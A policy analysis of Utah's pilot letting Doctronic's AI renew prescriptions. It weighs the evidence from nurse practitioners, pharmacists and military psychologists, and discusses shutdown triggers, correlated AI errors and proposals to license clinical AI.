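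Congress had already ordered the programme to close by mid-1997. That April the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the total cost at about $6.1 million, or $610,000 per psychologist, and concluded that the military had not shown a need for these psychologists. An earlier study by the contractor Vector Research had judged the costs more favourably. In 1999 the GAO reported that the graduates were giving good care but made little difference to military readiness and cost slightly more than the usual mix of psychologists and psychiatrists.

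The official reasons for closing the programme were need and cost, not safety. The closure ended only the training; the ten graduates could go on prescribing, so their patients did not have to find someone else.

California's Health Workforce Pilot Projects are closer to Utah's sandbox. Since the 1970s the state has let organisations test new roles for health workers that its licensing laws would otherwise forbid. A project that began in 2007 trained nurse practitioners, nurse-midwives and physician assistants to perform early abortions by aspiration. Researchers compared 5,675 of their procedures with 5,812 by physicians. Complications, most of them minor, followed 1.8% of the procedures by the newly trained clinicians and 0.9% of those by physicians. The difference was below the acceptable limit of two percentage points that the researchers had set beforehand.

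The California legislature made the new role permanent from January 2014. It had passed a law in 2012 so that clinicians trained in the project could keep working until then. Utah has no such arrangement for the months between the end of a successful pilot and a change in the law. Under another California project, ambulance crews took some patients to urgent care centres instead of hospitals. The sites testing this closed after enrolling very few people, but other parts of the project continued until the state wrote them into law.

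England narrowed the role of physician associates after it had become widespread. They have about two years of postgraduate training and work under doctors, but unlike American physician assistants, they cannot prescribe. The government ordered a review by Gillian Leng, a public health doctor, after several deaths. In one case, Emily Chesterton, 30, twice saw a physician associate she believed was a doctor. The associate missed a blood clot, and Chesterton died.

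Leng reported in July 2025 that research on the safety of physician associates was limited. She found no convincing case for abolishing the role or for leaving it unchanged. Her review recommended that associates not see undiagnosed patients except under clear national protocols, and that new associates work in hospitals for two years before moving to general practice. It also proposed renaming them "physician assistants" so that patients would not mistake them for doctors. The government accepted the recommendations.

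Leng had to rely partly on judgment because the health service had expanded the role for two decades without collecting good comparative data. Utah is collecting data earlier, but mostly on agreement. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had only anecdotal evidence of benefits. If that does not change, Doctronic's pilot could end as the military one did, with decent safety results but no convincing evidence on whether it was needed.

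### What happens to patients when the service stops

If the Office terminates Doctronic's agreement on a Friday afternoon, a patient with 60 lisinopril tablets left has plenty of time to find a doctor, but a patient who requested a renewal on Thursday is still waiting for an answer with two tablets left.

The contract does not require Doctronic to warn either of them or finish pending requests. The AI also does not have to keep medical records for patients, so a new clinician may have little information to work from. By contrast, a doctor who closes a practice is normally expected to give patients reasonable notice and help them transfer their records.

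Most of Doctronic's patients would have alternatives if the AI stopped renewing prescriptions. A pharmacist may be able to provide an emergency refill, and Doctronic could offer a visit with one of its own physicians. Patients who used the AI because they had no regular doctor would be most at risk. If 3,000 patients held 90-day supplies with evenly spread renewal dates, about 1,000 would run out in the first month.

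Sudden closures have done serious harm in pain treatment. In November 2022 the DEA immediately suspended the registration of a California doctor who treated patients with severe chronic pain. About a week later, one of those patients and his wife died by suicide. Federal agencies run an Opioid Rapid Response Program that warns state health officials when a prescriber's practice is about to close, so the officials can help patients find care. Doctronic's drugs are not controlled substances, and most are less dangerous to stop than opioids, but abruptly stopping an antidepressant or a beta blocker can still make patients ill.

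Every agreement should therefore include a plan for winding down the service. The company could have its physicians finish pending requests, contact everyone whose medication will run out within 60 days and send each patient a record of past renewals. Such a plan would also make officials' power to stop the service more credible, because they could shut down a faulty AI without leaving patients unable to renew their prescriptions.

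If a fault caused the shutdown, the company would have to trace patients who already have their tablets, because ending the agreement does not undo a renewal issued in error, such as a 90-day supply of apixaban.

### Which events should trigger a stop?

Returning to full physician review is usually the best first response to a problem, because patients keep the service but the AI can no longer act without a physician's approval. Review is not enough if reviewers cannot see the problem, such as a missing potassium test for a patient on lisinopril. In that case, the state should suspend renewals of the drug until the company can obtain the result.

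Utah could write specific triggers into its agreements:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A missed hard stop, or a death or hospital stay that a renewal may have caused | Full review of that medication group the same day |
| Three serious errors in 1,000 reviewed renewals | Full review of the whole service |
| A fault that reviewers cannot detect | Suspension of the affected drugs |
| A concealed injury, missing logs or lapsed insurance | Suspension of all AI renewals |
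| Too few patients to answer the pilot's questions | No extension |

Setting a lower error count as the trigger for full review catches more unsafe services but also penalises more acceptable ones. Suppose the state would tolerate one serious error in 1,000 renewals. A service with exactly that rate would reach three errors in 1,000 renewals about 8% of the time by chance, while a service with five times the rate would do so about 88% of the time. Lowering the trigger to two errors would catch the worse service 96% of the time, but would also penalise the acceptable one 26% of the time. Since full review takes some of the company's physician time and only delays patients' renewals, the lower trigger may be worth it for apixaban.

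These figures assume that physicians review all 1,000 renewals and recognise every serious error, so they suit the second phase better than the third. With a 10% sample, the state would need 10,000 renewals to apply the same test. A single death or missed hard stop should trigger full review without a statistical test, because the company can resume within days if the AI turns out not to be at fault.

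Someone must also be willing to use the power to suspend an AI, and the Office's November draft bill might discourage this. According to Nonalgorithmic, if an AI acts before a clinician's review, the draft would treat anyone with the authority or practical ability to "constrain, or disable" it as a health care provider, and an injured patient could recover the full loss from any one of them. A named physician who could suspend apixaban renewals might therefore face more liability than one without that power. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting people whose only control over the AI is the power to stop it.

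## Whether the record of nonphysician prescribers carries over to AI

In its proposal, Doctronic presented AI as the next step after wider prescribing powers for nonphysicians. The Cicero Institute uses the same comparison to promote its model licensing bill, writing that nurse practitioners and physician assistants "followed this path" of supervised practice and gradual improvement. Spelled out, the argument runs:

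1. Nonphysicians with limited authority have prescribed safely.
2. The limits explain much of that safety.
3. A state can put the same limits on software.
4. Therefore, a state can safely give software similar authority.

There is fairly good evidence that nonphysician clinicians prescribe safely. But much of it comes from clinicians who worked with few limits, so it does little to show that the limits made their prescribing safe.

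### Trials of nurses in place of doctors

In the 1990s, Mundinger, Kane, Lenz and colleagues (2000) randomly assigned patients in New York to a nurse practitioner or a physician for primary care. The nurse practitioners ran an independent practice, could prescribe, and had to meet the same productivity requirements as the physicians, according to Medical Economics. The study included 1,316 patients. After six months, patients with asthma or diabetes had done about equally well in both groups. Among patients with high blood pressure, those who saw nurse practitioners had slightly lower diastolic pressure (the second number in a reading), at 82 compared with 85 for those who saw physicians.

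California Healthline reported that the American Medical Association criticised the study's "narrow population" of mostly healthy, middle-aged Hispanic women on Medicaid. In an accompanying editorial, the internist Harold Sox wrote that the evidence that nurse practitioners and doctors are interchangeable was "far from convincing", according to FPM's *NPs rival MDs in primary care, says study* (2000).

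The small number of clinicians is a bigger weakness. *Systematic review of whether nurse practitioners working in primary care can provide equivalent care to doctors* lists seven nurse practitioners and 17 doctors in the trial. Seven unusually good nurse practitioners could have produced this result even if nurse practitioners did worse than doctors on average.

One later review, *Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care* (Laurant, van der Biezen and colleagues, 2018), pooled 18 trials for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Eight of the trials, with 36,529 patients, counted deaths. About 4.8 in 1,000 patients died under nurses' care and 6.3 in 1,000 under doctors', but the plausible range for the difference ran from 43% fewer deaths with nurses to 3% more. In many of the trials the nurses could ask a doctor for advice, so the results partly reflect care given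 with a doctor available.

A newer Cochrane review, Butler, Kirwan and colleagues' *Substitution of nurses for physicians in the hospital setting* (2026), covers sicker patients. According to Cochrane, it included 82 randomised studies with more than 28,000 patients in 20 countries and found little to no difference in deaths or patient safety events. Joan Carles March, a public health professor, told Science Media Centre Spain that the studies mixed different types of nurses with different levels of autonomy and supervision. The average result therefore cannot show how much autonomy is safe.

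### Pharmacists who prescribe

Greg Weeks and colleagues looked more directly at prescribing by nurses and pharmacists in a 2016 Cochrane review, which covered 46 studies and 37,337 participants, according to NZ Doctor. Patients' blood pressure, blood sugar and cholesterol were controlled about as well as under doctors. But information on adverse events was limited, according to NIHR, Britain's public funder of health research. This gap seriously weakens an argument about safety, because a prescriber can control most patients' blood pressure well and still make more dangerous mistakes with a few.

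*Effectiveness and safety of pharmacist prescribing* (Teahan, Sharp and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies, nearly all of which compared pharmacists with doctors. Of 153 outcomes, 46 were significantly better with pharmacists, four were significantly worse, and 74 showed no significant difference. The studies did not test the remaining 29 statistically.

If pharmacists and doctors performed equally well, chance would produce about three significant results in each direction among the 124 tested outcomes, far fewer than the 46 found. However, the reviewers rated the certainty of all the evidence as low or very low, and many studies did not account for differences between the two groups' patients. If the pharmacists' patients were healthier to begin with, the pharmacists' care would look better than it was.

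RxACTION, a trial in Alberta, Canada, avoided this problem by assigning patients at random. The trial, described in *Improving hypertension management through pharmacist prescribing* (Charrois, McAlister and colleagues, 2011), tested enhanced care by pharmacists, who can prescribe independently in Alberta, for patients with poorly controlled blood pressure. After six months, systolic pressure (the first number in a reading) had fallen by 18.3 points in the pharmacist group and 11.8 in the comparison group, according to *Coordinated Primary-Care Access in Rural and Suburban Alberta*. The pharmacists' patients also had more than twice the odds of reaching their target.

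This is good evidence for letting pharmacists manage blood pressure, but weaker evidence for Utah's renewal pilots. The pharmacists measured blood pressure, changed drugs and doses, and saw patients again to check whether the changes had worked. Doctronic's AI can do none of this when it renews lisinopril. The pharmacists' patients also got more attention than the comparison group, which may explain some of the benefit.

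### Emergency departments where nurse practitioners did worse

The most important evidence against nurse practitioners comes from US veterans' hospitals, which began letting nurse practitioners practise without physician supervision in December 2016. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) studied 1.1 million visits to 44 emergency departments, where 156 nurse practitioners and 1,348 physicians treated patients.

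Nurse practitioners saw healthier patients than physicians did, so a simple comparison would have been badly misleading. Among patients who saw a nurse practitioner, 0.8% later had a preventable hospital stay, against 1.4% of those who saw a physician. To account for the difference in patients' health, Chan and Chen used the staff schedule, which each department set months in advance. On a day with more nurse practitioners on duty, an arriving patient was more likely to see one, for reasons unrelated to her illness. Chan and Chen could therefore estimate the effect of seeing a nurse practitioner rather than a physician by comparing patients who came to the same department at similar times, but on days with different staffing.

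This reversed the result. Nurse practitioners increased the length of a visit by 11%, its cost by 7% and preventable hospital stays within 30 days by 20%. The last increase amounts to only roughly two or three extra stays per 1,000 patients. The study found no statistically significant effect on deaths.

Nursing groups objected. Jennifer Schmitz, then president of the Emergency Nurses Association, said in 2022 that the association had "concerns about the study's methodology", according to *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED*. Chan and Chen have since checked their method in several ways. For example, patients' characteristics were about the same regardless of how many nurse practitioners were on duty, as one would expect if the schedule were effectively random. The study appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2026, and it is more convincing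 on this point than a trial with seven nurse practitioners.

The gap between nurse practitioners and physicians in Chan and Chen's study varied with the patient and the clinician. The differences in cost and length of stay were smaller for patients with fewer other illnesses. Giving nurse practitioners the simplest quarter of cases added about a fifth as much net cost as giving them a quarter of average complexity. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would be more productive than a randomly chosen physician up to 38% of the time. In Smith's *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*, an interview for the American Medical Association, Chan called a professional title "a coarse signal of productivity" and said the results might not apply to primary care.

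In a 2025 study, Janet Currie and Jonathan Zhang examined primary care for veterans. According to Chan and Chen's summary, nurse practitioners and physician assistants may have done no worse than doctors, but had to work under supervision for most of the study period.

### Why studies of state laws can reach a different answer

States that let nurse practitioners practise independently have seen some benefits, including the fall in deaths related to mental health that Alexander and Schnell found. Traczynski and Udalova (2018) found more routine check-ups and some signs of better care after such a change. Other studies found little effect.

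These results can be consistent with the findings from the veterans' hospitals. In a hypothetical town, 1,000 people have untreated high blood pressure and the doctors have time for 600. If a doctor prevents 10 strokes per 1,000 patients treated, the doctors alone would prevent six. If a nurse practitioner prevents nine per 1,000, nurse practitioners treating the other 400 people would prevent between three and four more. The town would have fewer strokes with the nurse practitioners, even though each patient would do slightly better with a doctor.

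The same reasoning is the best argument for AI renewals. An AI that is somewhat worse than a physician could still help people who would otherwise go without their drugs. To make this argument for Doctronic, Utah would have to show that many Doctronic patients could not have gotten a renewal elsewhere, which anecdotes about the benefits cannot establish.

### Do the limits make these clinicians safe?

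The nurse practitioners in the New York trial had the same authority as the doctors, and RxACTION's pharmacists could prescribe independently, so a short drug list or a strict protocol cannot explain their good results. Most of the pharmacist studies that Teahan and colleagues reviewed involved a protocol or an agreement with a doctor, but results were similar whichever kind of authority the pharmacists had.

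The limits on nonphysician prescribers are the part of the arrangement that a state can copy for software. But the more defenders of AI rely on studies of independent clinicians, the less they can credit those limits for the results.

Chan and Chen's finding about simpler cases suggests that less trained clinicians do better, relative to physicians, when they see only those cases. Nolla Health's exclusion of severe acne and pregnancy follows the same principle. But Chan and Chen also found that some of the gaps narrowed among clinicians who had treated more patients, which suggests that training and experience matter too.

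Older evidence makes a stronger case for training. Around the start of the 20th century, many midwives worked without a licence. Chan and Chen cite two studies which found that maternal and infant deaths fell meaningfully when governments began to license midwives. An uneducated midwife could have followed a written list of emergencies only if she recognised them.

The checklist for contraceptive pills in the El Paso study had a similar weakness, because it relied on women knowing their own blood pressure. A pharmacist using much the same list would have measured it, so how well the checklist protects patients depends on who applies it.

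Clinicians also notice things that no protocol covers. Michael Massey, a family medicine resident in Maryland, described one such case for *Healthcare workers warn*, published by the American Federation of Teachers, a union that also represents health workers. During an in-person visit, Massey realised that a patient had missed several appointments and that his dementia had progressed further than anyone had recognised. Massey arranged for him to come back within weeks. An AI that asked only about the patient's tablets might have renewed them correctly without detecting that his dementia had worsened.

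Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for checks, as *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* points out. Easier renewals remove some of those visits, even when the AI makes no mistakes. A nurse practitioner who takes over renewals from a doctor can still offer the patient an overdue cancer screening.

The effect of personal stakes is harder to measure. John Whyte of the American Medical Association told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as finding an answer. A nurse practitioner may plausibly take more care because she could lose her career. But good and bad practitioners face the same stakes, and Chan and Chen found larger differences within each profession than between nurse practitioners and physicians, so fear of losing a licence evidently does not make everyone perform equally well.

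None of the large reviews separates these explanations. Laurant and colleagues could not determine what level of nursing education gave the best results. A trial could give the same protocol to groups with different training and compare how often they renewed drugs they should have stopped. Until someone runs one, it is reasonable to think that limits, training and stakes all contribute, and there is no good reason to assume that the limits alone would be enough.

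### One missing question and 100 patients

Software follows some limits better than people do. If Doctronic's program checks every renewal against the formulary before sending it, the AI cannot renew an unlisted drug, however persuasive the patient is, whereas a tired clinician might. But software's mistakes also follow a different pattern from clinicians' mistakes.

Suppose 100 people on lisinopril use a potassium-based salt substitute, and each sees a different clinician. One clinician in ten never asks about salt substitutes. On average, 10 of the patients will have a renewal from someone who missed the danger. Now suppose all 100 use the same AI, and there is a one in ten chance that its interview leaves out the question. The average is still 10, but the possible outcomes are very different:

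| | 100 clinicians | One AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of patients missed | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that no patient is missed | Under 0.01% | 90% |
| Chance that more than 20 are missed | Under 0.1% | 10% |
| Chance that all 100 are missed | Almost none | 10% |

A patient's risk from a single renewal is one in ten with either, so she has no reason to prefer one over the other, but the state does because it could face 100 cases of dangerous potassium levels instead of 10.

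The difference between clinicians and AI also matters to a patient who needs several renewals. If a different clinician handles each of her next four renewals, and each has a one in ten chance of not asking the question, the chance that none of them asks it is one in 10,000. If the same AI handles all four, the chance stays at one in ten, because an interview that lacks the question will lack it every time. Changing companies may not help if both use the same underlying model.

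Real clinicians are less independent than this. Many patients see the same doctor every time, and that doctor will repeat her own omissions. A whole profession can also make the same mistake. In the 1980s, American doctors widely used flecainide and similar drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, until a 1989 trial showed that patients taking them were more likely to die. Second opinions would not have helped, because the doctors had all learned the same thing.

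An AI's errors are not perfectly uniform either. Language models are non-deterministic, so the same input can produce different outputs, as *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* discusses. An AI might randomly skip the question about salt substitutes in one conversation out of ten, which would spread its mistakes among patients much like those of the 100 clinicians. A company can remove this variation by having the AI ask a fixed list of questions. This is worth doing, but the company then needs to be very sure that the list is right.

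### What is easier with software

A mistake that an AI makes with every patient is easier to find than one that only some clinicians make. If the AI's fixed interview never asks about salt substitutes, one tester posing as a patient who uses them can discover the omission, and the finding applies to every patient given that interview. If ten of 100 clinicians never ask, the tester would have to visit all 100 to identify them. This advantage is limited to dangers that somebody thinks to test for.

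Mundinger's team had seven nurse practitioners in its trial and had to assume they were typical of their profession. A company can run a trial of the very AI system that patients will use, but the result may soon be out of date. Mundinger's team published in 2000 on patients who had enrolled up to five years earlier, and nurse practitioners had not changed much in the meantime. By the end of an AI trial that long, the company would probably have replaced the model several times.

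With the complete log that Doctronic has promised, investigators can rerun a case, which they can't do with a person. A nurse practitioner may not remember why she renewed a drug in March, and by the time she is asked, she knows how the case turned out. Investigators could give the AI the original conversation 100 times and count how often it makes the same decision. They could also change one fact, such as the patient's age or first language, to see whether the decision changes.

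Nobody can reproduce the original conditions, though, unless the company has kept the version it was using. The Cicero Institute's bill requires companies to save each version's decision logic, instructions and weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) for two years, so that regulators can "replay" a decision. But it exempts components that the company cannot access, such as another firm's language model. If a company builds its service on such a model, the exemption could cover the part that made the decision. Two years is also too short in Utah, where a patient may have up to four years after a malpractice error to sue.

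Finally, a company can correct or stop an AI everywhere at once. If researchers discovered that lisinopril was dangerous with another common drug, Doctronic could block the combination the same day. Thousands of clinicians would take much longer to change their prescribing after a warning letter, and some would never read it. This partly offsets the risk of shared errors, although a bad update spreads just as fast.

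Some of these differences favour people and some favour software, but they mean that a state cannot copy its rules for nurse practitioners and expect the same protection. Reviewing 10% of a nurse practitioner's charts makes sense because habits differ from one practitioner to another. For an AI, the state would learn more by putting some of that effort into testing each new version before patients use it.

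### Proposals to license AI like a clinician

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Bressman, Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra proposed licensing generative AI much as states license clinicians. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, an AI would first pass technical tests of defined skills, then work under supervision in accredited centres, as a doctor does in residency. Its licence would set out which tasks it could do, for which patients and with how much independence. Hospitals could add their own restrictions.

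As in the human system, a digital licensing board could also put an AI on probation, order a fix, or suspend its licence, and would publish its actions in a database. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for errors in higher-risk tasks, while the developer would be liable for errors in low-risk tasks that the AI did more independently. This division of liability would be clearer than Doctronic's terms, under which each renewal counts as the practice of medicine by a physician who may never see the case.

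Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made a similar proposal in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026). They want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, whose certification would bind the states. Bergman told Penn LDI that tools that only help clinicians work faster cannot make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, so some AI will have to handle cases independently.

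The Cicero Institute would leave the decision to states. The three proposals differ on some basic questions:

| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues | Cicero Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would grant the licence | Ideally a federal digital board | A new federal office | A state licensing division |
| Entry requirement | Technical tests of defined skills | At least the median human score on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam | Insurance, bonding, safety and reporting requirements |
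| Supervised period | A pilot in accredited centres | A set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing cases | A provisional licence, normally for two years, with restrictions the state may choose |
| After licensing | Annual retesting and reports on performance | Renewal every one or two years, with monitoring | Audits and reports of harmful events |

Bergman's licensing exam would be the easiest requirement to administer and probably the least informative. Bressman rightly argues that passing a board-style exam "is no longer a meaningful benchmark", because a model can answer test questions very well and still invent facts, agree too readily with the patient or behave unpredictably. In the British experiment, language models identified conditions well by themselves but not when ordinary people described the symptoms, a weakness that an exam can miss. Exams work better for people because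 someone who has learned enough medicine to pass has usually also learned to talk to patients. Bergman's group also adds a supervised period, which would catch some of what the exam missed.

It is also hard to decide what to license. The Bressman proposal would give developers a licence for the base model, according to *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* (Trang, 2025). Yet the same model may be safe in a clinic that gives it our patient's latest potassium result and unsafe on a website that does not. Bergman says that clinical risk lies at "the deployment layer", meaning the service in which a company or clinic uses the model. A licence should therefore cover a particular service, including its sources of information and its arrangements for reaching a doctor. The Bressman proposal partly provides for this by letting hospitals approve an AI locally, but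 that would not cover patients who go straight to a company's website.

The Cicero Institute's bill avoids this problem by licensing the company that operates the service. But to grant a full licence, the state must find that the service "meets or exceeds human benchmarks", and the bill does not specify which humans. A company that could choose its comparison group could make a mediocre AI look excellent by picking weak clinicians, since clinicians differ widely even within a profession. Chan and Chen estimate that a clinician at the 25th percentile of productivity costs the veterans' health system about $900,000 a year more in medical spending than one at the 75th percentile in the same profession.

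The bill also exempts some of the sickest patients from any cap a state sets on the number of patients during the trial, to give people in need earlier access. The exemption covers patients with a severe illness or several chronic conditions if they consent and a physician refers them or attests to their condition. Yet the evidence from emergency departments suggests starting less experienced clinicians on simple cases, and there is no obvious reason to do the reverse with AI.

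### Objections to licensing

Some doctors find the idea interesting but incomplete. In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) argue that someone would still need to assess each model's potential for harm before patients used it, so some central regulation would remain necessary. They also ask who would take responsibility for a model's errors, and doubt whether medical boards' methods could work for AI without new technical expertise.

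The nurses and doctors who spoke to the AFT oppose licensing AI more strongly. They fear that hospitals would use it instead of hiring staff, especially in rural areas, and Massey predicts that fewer doctors would choose primary care. These concerns are reasonable, although the union's members also have jobs to protect. Massey's complaint that "it doesn't seem like there would be any accountability" is too strong, because the Cicero bill requires insurance and a licensed physician as medical director, and lets the state suspend or revoke the licence. But the bill also limits some damages during the trial period, so injured patients could receive less compensation while the AI was least proven.

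A more basic objection is that licensing may not improve the quality of work as much as its supporters expect. Apart from the early studies of midwives, there is little evidence on how much it does. Chan and Chen note that research on modern occupations shows more clearly that licensing raises licence holders' pay, but not how much of the increase reflects better work and how much reflects less competition. A licence for AI could likewise protect the first companies to get one while giving patients little information about the service.

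Regulators could make testing more informative for AI by requiring things they cannot require of people. An AI could work through 3,000 practical cases overnight after every update, which would be unreasonable to ask of a nurse practitioner each time she learned something new. Bressman and his colleagues propose retesting each year, which is frequent by human standards but too rare for a service that may change every month.

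Even then, a licence might allow less than Utah's agreements do. Bergman suggested that an AI in a rural clinic that had passed its exams and completed its supervised period could take histories and recommend next steps "but not prescribe without a clinician".
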